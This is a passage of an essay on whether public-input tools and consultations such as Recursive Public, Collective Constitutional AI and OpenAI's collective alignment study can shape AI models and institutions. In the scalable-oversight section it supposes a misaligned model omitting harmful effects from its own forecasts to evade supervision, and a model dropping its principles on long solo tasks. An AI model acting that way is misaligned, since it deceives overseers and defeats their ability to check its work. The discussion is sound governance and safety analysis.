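The Department for Transport's tool goes further and searches separately for rare themes that matter to policy. In the live pilots, it found 90% of the 749 rare themes on the reviewers' final lists. But the blind test covered only main themes, and in the pilots the reviewers started from the tool's list and read a random sample of responses. Someone who reads 200 of 10,000 responses has about a one in ten chance of seeing a view that five people expressed.

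## Can knowing what people want make AI systems and institutions act on it?

An accurate report of what people want has no effect until someone acts on it. For an AI model, developers have to turn public opinion into principles and train the model on them, and the training has to change how the model behaves. For an institution, someone with authority has to read the report and decide differently because of it. Marnette worked on this problem mainly by co-authoring the Recursive Public report, while Turan and others developed the fullest theory of it.

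### A formula for aligning a model with a population

Konya and colleagues set out three "mandates". They want a record of humanity's wishes that nearly everyone trusts and anyone can use for free. They want powerful institutions to build deliberation into their decisions. And they want the most powerful AI systems to pursue the recorded wishes. Marnette joined the discussions behind the paper, but doing so did not commit him to these mandates.

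The record would be a table called a Will matrix. Each row is a person, each column is a statement about the future, and each cell holds the degree to which that person wants it. An AI system would use the table to choose between actions in four steps:

1. An LLM predicts the effects of each possible action.
2. An LLM scores how well those effects fit each statement, from −1 (they contradict it) to 1 (they fulfil it).
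3. A rule combines everyone's opinions of a statement into one weight, also between −1 and 1.
4. The system multiplies each score by the statement's weight, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose the members of the union from the earlier example work in a warehouse where an AI system sets the rota. The numbers are invented, and the weights are in brackets.

| Action | Workers can plan childcare (0.8) | The warehouse can fill urgent orders (0.3) | Total |
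|---|---|---|---|
| Fix shifts two weeks ahead | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.60 |
| Fix shifts two days ahead | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.38 |

The system would fix shifts two weeks ahead. But if the table listed the second statement in five slightly different wordings, the totals would become 0.12 and 0.34, and the system would choose two days. Talk to the City has a similar problem when it ranks topics by number of claims. Konya and colleagues offer this sum only as an example, and they list the choice of a fair rule as an open problem.

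Konya and colleagues ask people to judge outcomes, whereas developers often ask them to rate a model's answers. People can misjudge where an answer will lead. Someone's opinion of an outcome also applies to any action that produces it, including actions that nobody has rated. The method depends on an LLM's forecast of what each action will lead to, and Konya and colleagues accept that it is reliable only for actions whose effects a model can predict accurately.

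They also suggest a tax to make companies care about the result. A company would pay its AI system's revenue multiplied by the degree of misalignment, a number between 0 and 1. With revenue of $10 billion and misalignment of 0.2, it would owe $2 billion. The tax would give companies a strong incentive to lower the measured number whether or not the system improves, so it risks the Goodhart problem that worried AOI's founder, Eckersley.

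### How far public input has travelled

The Recursive Public report, which Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute published in November 2023, lists Marnette as one of seven authors. OpenAI paid for the project as one of ten "democratic inputs", public processes whose results are meant to shape how an AI model behaves. The team argued that AI changes too fast for a single consultation, so the results of each one should feed into the next, a process they called recursion.

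The international group agreed easily on general priorities. At least 70% of voters agreed on 307 of its 389 statements. A youth group then considered a narrower question, whether an AI system's answers on matters such as women's rights should depend on where people use it. Only 2 of its 51 statements reached that level of agreement. The drop may partly reflect the change in participants, but the team noted that other work had found the same pattern.

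This is awkward for training a model on the results, because a model has to answer specific questions. The young participants voted 195 to 74 against ChatGPT following the laws of a country that does not respect human rights. They also voted 144 to 106 for AI tools in very religious countries to reflect those countries' traditions. A developer still would not know what the model should do when a tradition conflicts with a human right.

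The sample was also skewed. The team recruited the international group without a budget, through a website, newsletters and personal contacts. Just over half of its members lived in the UK, about 65% were men, and about half worked in or around AI. The team defended unrepresentative groups by citing vTaiwan's principle that people with a stake in an issue should take part, which vTaiwan followed when it brought together Uber drivers, taxi drivers and passengers. That is a good way to discover issues, but it doesn't give anyone a mandate to speak for the public.

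The project was also not tied to a decision. The team sent its findings to OpenAI and admitted that this departed from the usual vTaiwan process, in which Taiwan's parliament makes the decision. They asked for a follow-up that would focus on one concrete choice by a company and have some real power over it.

Public input seems to have gone further in Taiwan. In the meeting that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs transcribed, Audrey Tang told Turan that her team was using transcripts of two public workshops to "constitutionally align" TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model with government backing. Turan asked if she meant Anthropic's method, which trains a model on a written set of principles called a constitution. Tang called TAIDE "the people's AI" but gave no results from the training, so her remark shows only that the work was under way. Talk to the City, which could not yet import the workshop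 videos, had no part in preparing the material. People did much of the reading and summarising by hand.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs public processes for governing technology, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About a thousand Americans, chosen to be representative, helped write a constitution, and the partners trained a model on it. On its *Alignment Assemblies* page, the Collective Intelligence Project cites the experiment as part of its evidence that democracy "can do a good job deciding how to govern AI". The experiment is a better test of the AI route than Recursive Public because it used the public's principles to train a model. But it was a research project that a company had chosen to run, and it gave the public no continuing right to amend the rules.

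Two years later, OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

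The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

Researchers used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. A reasoning model wrote proposals and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's, and, separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, such as how people want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but reading by hand will not scale to much larger groups.

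OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The reviewers had reasons that participants could not weigh, including the risk that a more permissive rule would help someone manipulate people on a mass scale. But OpenAI also chose the prompts and had the final say, and it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The study is good evidence that public input can change a company's written rules when the company is willing.

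In 2026, AI companies still describe outside input as part of their work. OpenAI lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in. Anthropic has begun talks with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, and hopes these "might inform" its model's constitution and the behaviours it tests for. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) also thank external reviewers in *Claude's Constitution*. Such expert advice may well improve a document, but it is no substitute for input from the many people the model will affect. An analysis in Lawfare left open whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

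In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes moving some decisions from AI companies to a citizens' assembly. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both the leading labs and national governments. Its independence would stop a company from choosing the questions and discarding the answers it disliked. Governments or companies would still have to agree to carry out the assembly's decisions.

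### Does a model follow the principles it learns?

Even a constitution that the public wrote and a company adopted is useful only if training makes the model follow it. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour, but a principle can shape behaviour without controlling it in every case. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning models "are not perfect rule followers" and that its Spec leaves room for interpretation. Under one rule, for instance, a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Models could interpret this in several ways and so rank the same answers differently. The 2025 study did not test whether the changes to the Spec altered the behaviour of OpenAI's models, because the company had not yet published the new version.

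Training on people's ratings is also limited because, as Konya and colleagues point out, a model that learns to predict those ratings is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people rated. A company that trained a model on the public's verdicts about a fixed set of prompts could therefore get a model that handles few other prompts well. People's reasons may carry over to new prompts better than their verdicts do. If so, Talk to the City's reports would be more useful for training than a table of votes, because they keep those reasons. But none of the projects above trained a model on such a report, so this is only a plausible use.

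Consulting more people cannot make training more reliable. A model that follows a principle in conversation but drops it when working alone on a long task would do the same even if a million people had approved the principle.

### Why asking more people does not supervise an AI system

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check themselves. Suppose a model writes 50,000 lines of code with a subtle security flaw. A survey could confirm that everyone who uses the software would prefer it without the flaw, but it would not reveal the flaw. "Scalable" here refers to the growing difficulty of the work, while in AOI's "scalable coordination" it refers to the growing number of people.

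Konya and colleagues think their formula could help with oversight, since people would need to judge only outcomes and an LLM would link actions to those outcomes. They list what this would take: enough computing power to score every action, a Will matrix that covers a growing range of outcomes, accurate forecasts of what each action will do, and accurate judgements of how those outcomes fit people's wishes. Public consultation supplies only the matrix. Forecasting is the hard part, because predicting what the 50,000 lines will do requires finding the flaw.

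They also speculate that the model under supervision could make the forecasts itself, so that supervision would improve as the model did. They call this "strong symbiotic improvement" and describe it as a conjecture that needs experiments. But a misaligned model could leave a harmful effect out of its forecast, and a more capable model could do this more convincingly. Someone else would have to check the forecasts, so the original problem of supervision would remain.

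The public can still tell overseers what to look for. In a 2023 pilot with OpenAI, the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to rank the risks from LLMs that worried them most, and planned to use the list to inform tests of models and decisions about releasing them. But Divya Siddarth, one of the project's founders, said that you can't ask people, "What kinds of evaluations would you design for models?" (Andresen, 2023, *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*). Her co-founder Saffron Huang thought that the public's specific worries should count, and that experts know which of them a test can measure. A Talk to the City report would suit the task of gathering the public's worries.

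### Getting an institution to act

The other route goes through ministries, parliaments and companies. Konya and colleagues say the first step is to find a decision whose makers are already supposed to serve the public, such as a vote in a legislature. Each representative usually judges mentally how well a bill matches what people want, so a report on what people want has to reach representatives in a usable form before they vote. If an institution has some other goal, reformers would have to replace that goal, which probably requires support from powerful people inside.

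Konya and colleagues expect resistance, because giving the public more influence over an institution takes influence from someone else. They propose appealing to existing incentives by persuading politicians that listening will help them win re-election, and companies that it will raise sales. This could work where voters and customers can already punish bad decisions. It is much less promising for institutions they can't punish, whose behaviour most needs to change. For governments that operate "more like mafias than democracies", they say only that "more revolutionary approaches might be necessary".

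Taiwan provides the best precedent. The Recursive Public team says that vTaiwan's deliberations have contributed to legislation, which is evidence that online consultation can influence law. But the process also included meetings with the people concerned, and a parliament had to pass the laws, so software wasn't solely responsible for the result.

The evidence for Talk to the City in Taiwan consists mostly of plans, such as the one for the coming AI law that Jia-Wei Cui described to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The Collective Intelligence Project also expected a consultation it ran with the ministry to shape a public ideas competition and inform policy over the next year. Neither statement shows that a report changed a rule. To show that, someone would have to record what officials intended before they read the report, what they did afterwards, and why.

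Micah Weinberg of the Carnegie Endowment gives the most developed recent defence of such tools in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026). He argues that the technology for large-scale deliberation already exists and that the obstacles are political and bureaucratic. He cites Fort Collins, Colorado, where AI analysis helped officials deal with more than 4,000 long responses about a contested land-use question. This is evidence that a city can now read what its residents write, but it doesn't show whether doing so changed the city's decision.

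Weinberg argues that governments lack enforceable contracts, the capacity to audit what they buy, and staff who understand AI. Vendors then make choices that no one elected them to make, such as which opinions to show first. Talk to the City avoids part of this problem because it is open source, so a city with the right staff could inspect the code and run its own copy, though it would probably still depend on a commercial company for the LLM.

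He also suggests using AI to trace what happens to public input after a consultation. Organisers and independent auditors could compare people's recommendations with later laws, and publish a record of which recommendations officials used or discarded. This would not force anyone to act, but it would make it easier to notice when officials ignore people. It could also provide the missing evidence on whether reports like Talk to the City's make a difference.

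### Objections from democratic theory

Some critics call company-funded consultations "democracy-washing", meaning that they make decisions look democratic when companies still make them alone. Recursive Public is open to this charge, since OpenAI paid for it and had no duty to act on it. Its team could fairly reply that they had acknowledged this and asked for more power. The charge is weaker against OpenAI's 2025 study, which led to changes, although OpenAI decided which ones.

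Whoever chooses the question can influence the answer. Recursive Public tried to reduce this influence by asking participants to set the agenda, and Talk to the City's open questions serve the same purpose. Organisers still decide whom to invite, which topics to pursue and which results to show. The consensus map in the Recursive Public report, for example, included only statements on which at least 75% of voters gave the same answer, and a statement could qualify with as few as six votes. A reader who saw only the map might think the public was more united than it was.

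Another worry is that listening to people is not the same as helping them deliberate. Tang's warning about a "glorified focus group" applied to a tool that had no way of finding cruxes. She has since compared handing deliberation over to simulated citizens to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us, which makes us no stronger however much they lift. This is a good argument against replacing a discussion, but a weaker one against a tool that analyzes what people wrote and reports the result back to them.

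AOI has conceded that its tool lacks the recursive loop needed to carry a conversation forward, so organisers have to add their own step for taking the results back to people. In the Taiwanese part of Recursive Public, about 40 people met in person to discuss the online results, and 36 more then added their opinions online. Few people took part, but they could respond to a summary before anyone treated it as final.

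Lazar and Manuali (2024) make a deeper objection in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They argue that democracy exists partly to let people with conflicting interests live together, which requires the losers to accept defeat. A majority vote gives them a reason to accept it, because anyone can understand the process and check the count. If an LLM writes a compromise, the losing side cannot inspect how it weighed their views, and another run might produce a different result. Lazar and Manuali conclude that LLMs should not be used in formal decisions, even if they write well.

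They also doubt that a shortage of ideas holds politics back. People in experiments may approve a compromise because little is at stake, or because its wording is vague enough to hide their disagreement. Someone who leaves politics to an AI representative gives up the chance to take part and to change their mind by meeting opponents.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine partly addresses the complaint about opacity. Participants write down their opinions, and an LLM drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a fixed voting rule picks a winner. People then criticise the winning statement and vote on revised versions. In experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups ended up less divided. Anyone can inspect the voting rule, and the participants make the final choice. But a model still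 predicts the rankings, and a losing group could reasonably dispute them if the decision affected its wages or rights.

Much of this objection does not apply to Talk to the City as long as no one treats its reports as final judgments. Lazar and Manuali accept that summaries could help governments use public comments if developers test them for the right things, including whether they preserve rare but important opinions. They also see value in Recursive Public as a place for citizens to learn what others think, outside formal decision-making. Weinberg would allow the tools further into government, but he too wants independent tests. He would bar any tool from public deliberation if it protected dissenting views less well than human analysts do.

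In practice, a tool that informs a decision can come close to making it. If a minister has 50,000 comments and time to read only a five-page summary, whatever the summary leaves out has little chance of affecting the decision. Weinberg suggests showing people how the tool categorised their words and letting them report mistakes. They could then correct the summary before the minister read it, though the minister could still ignore them.
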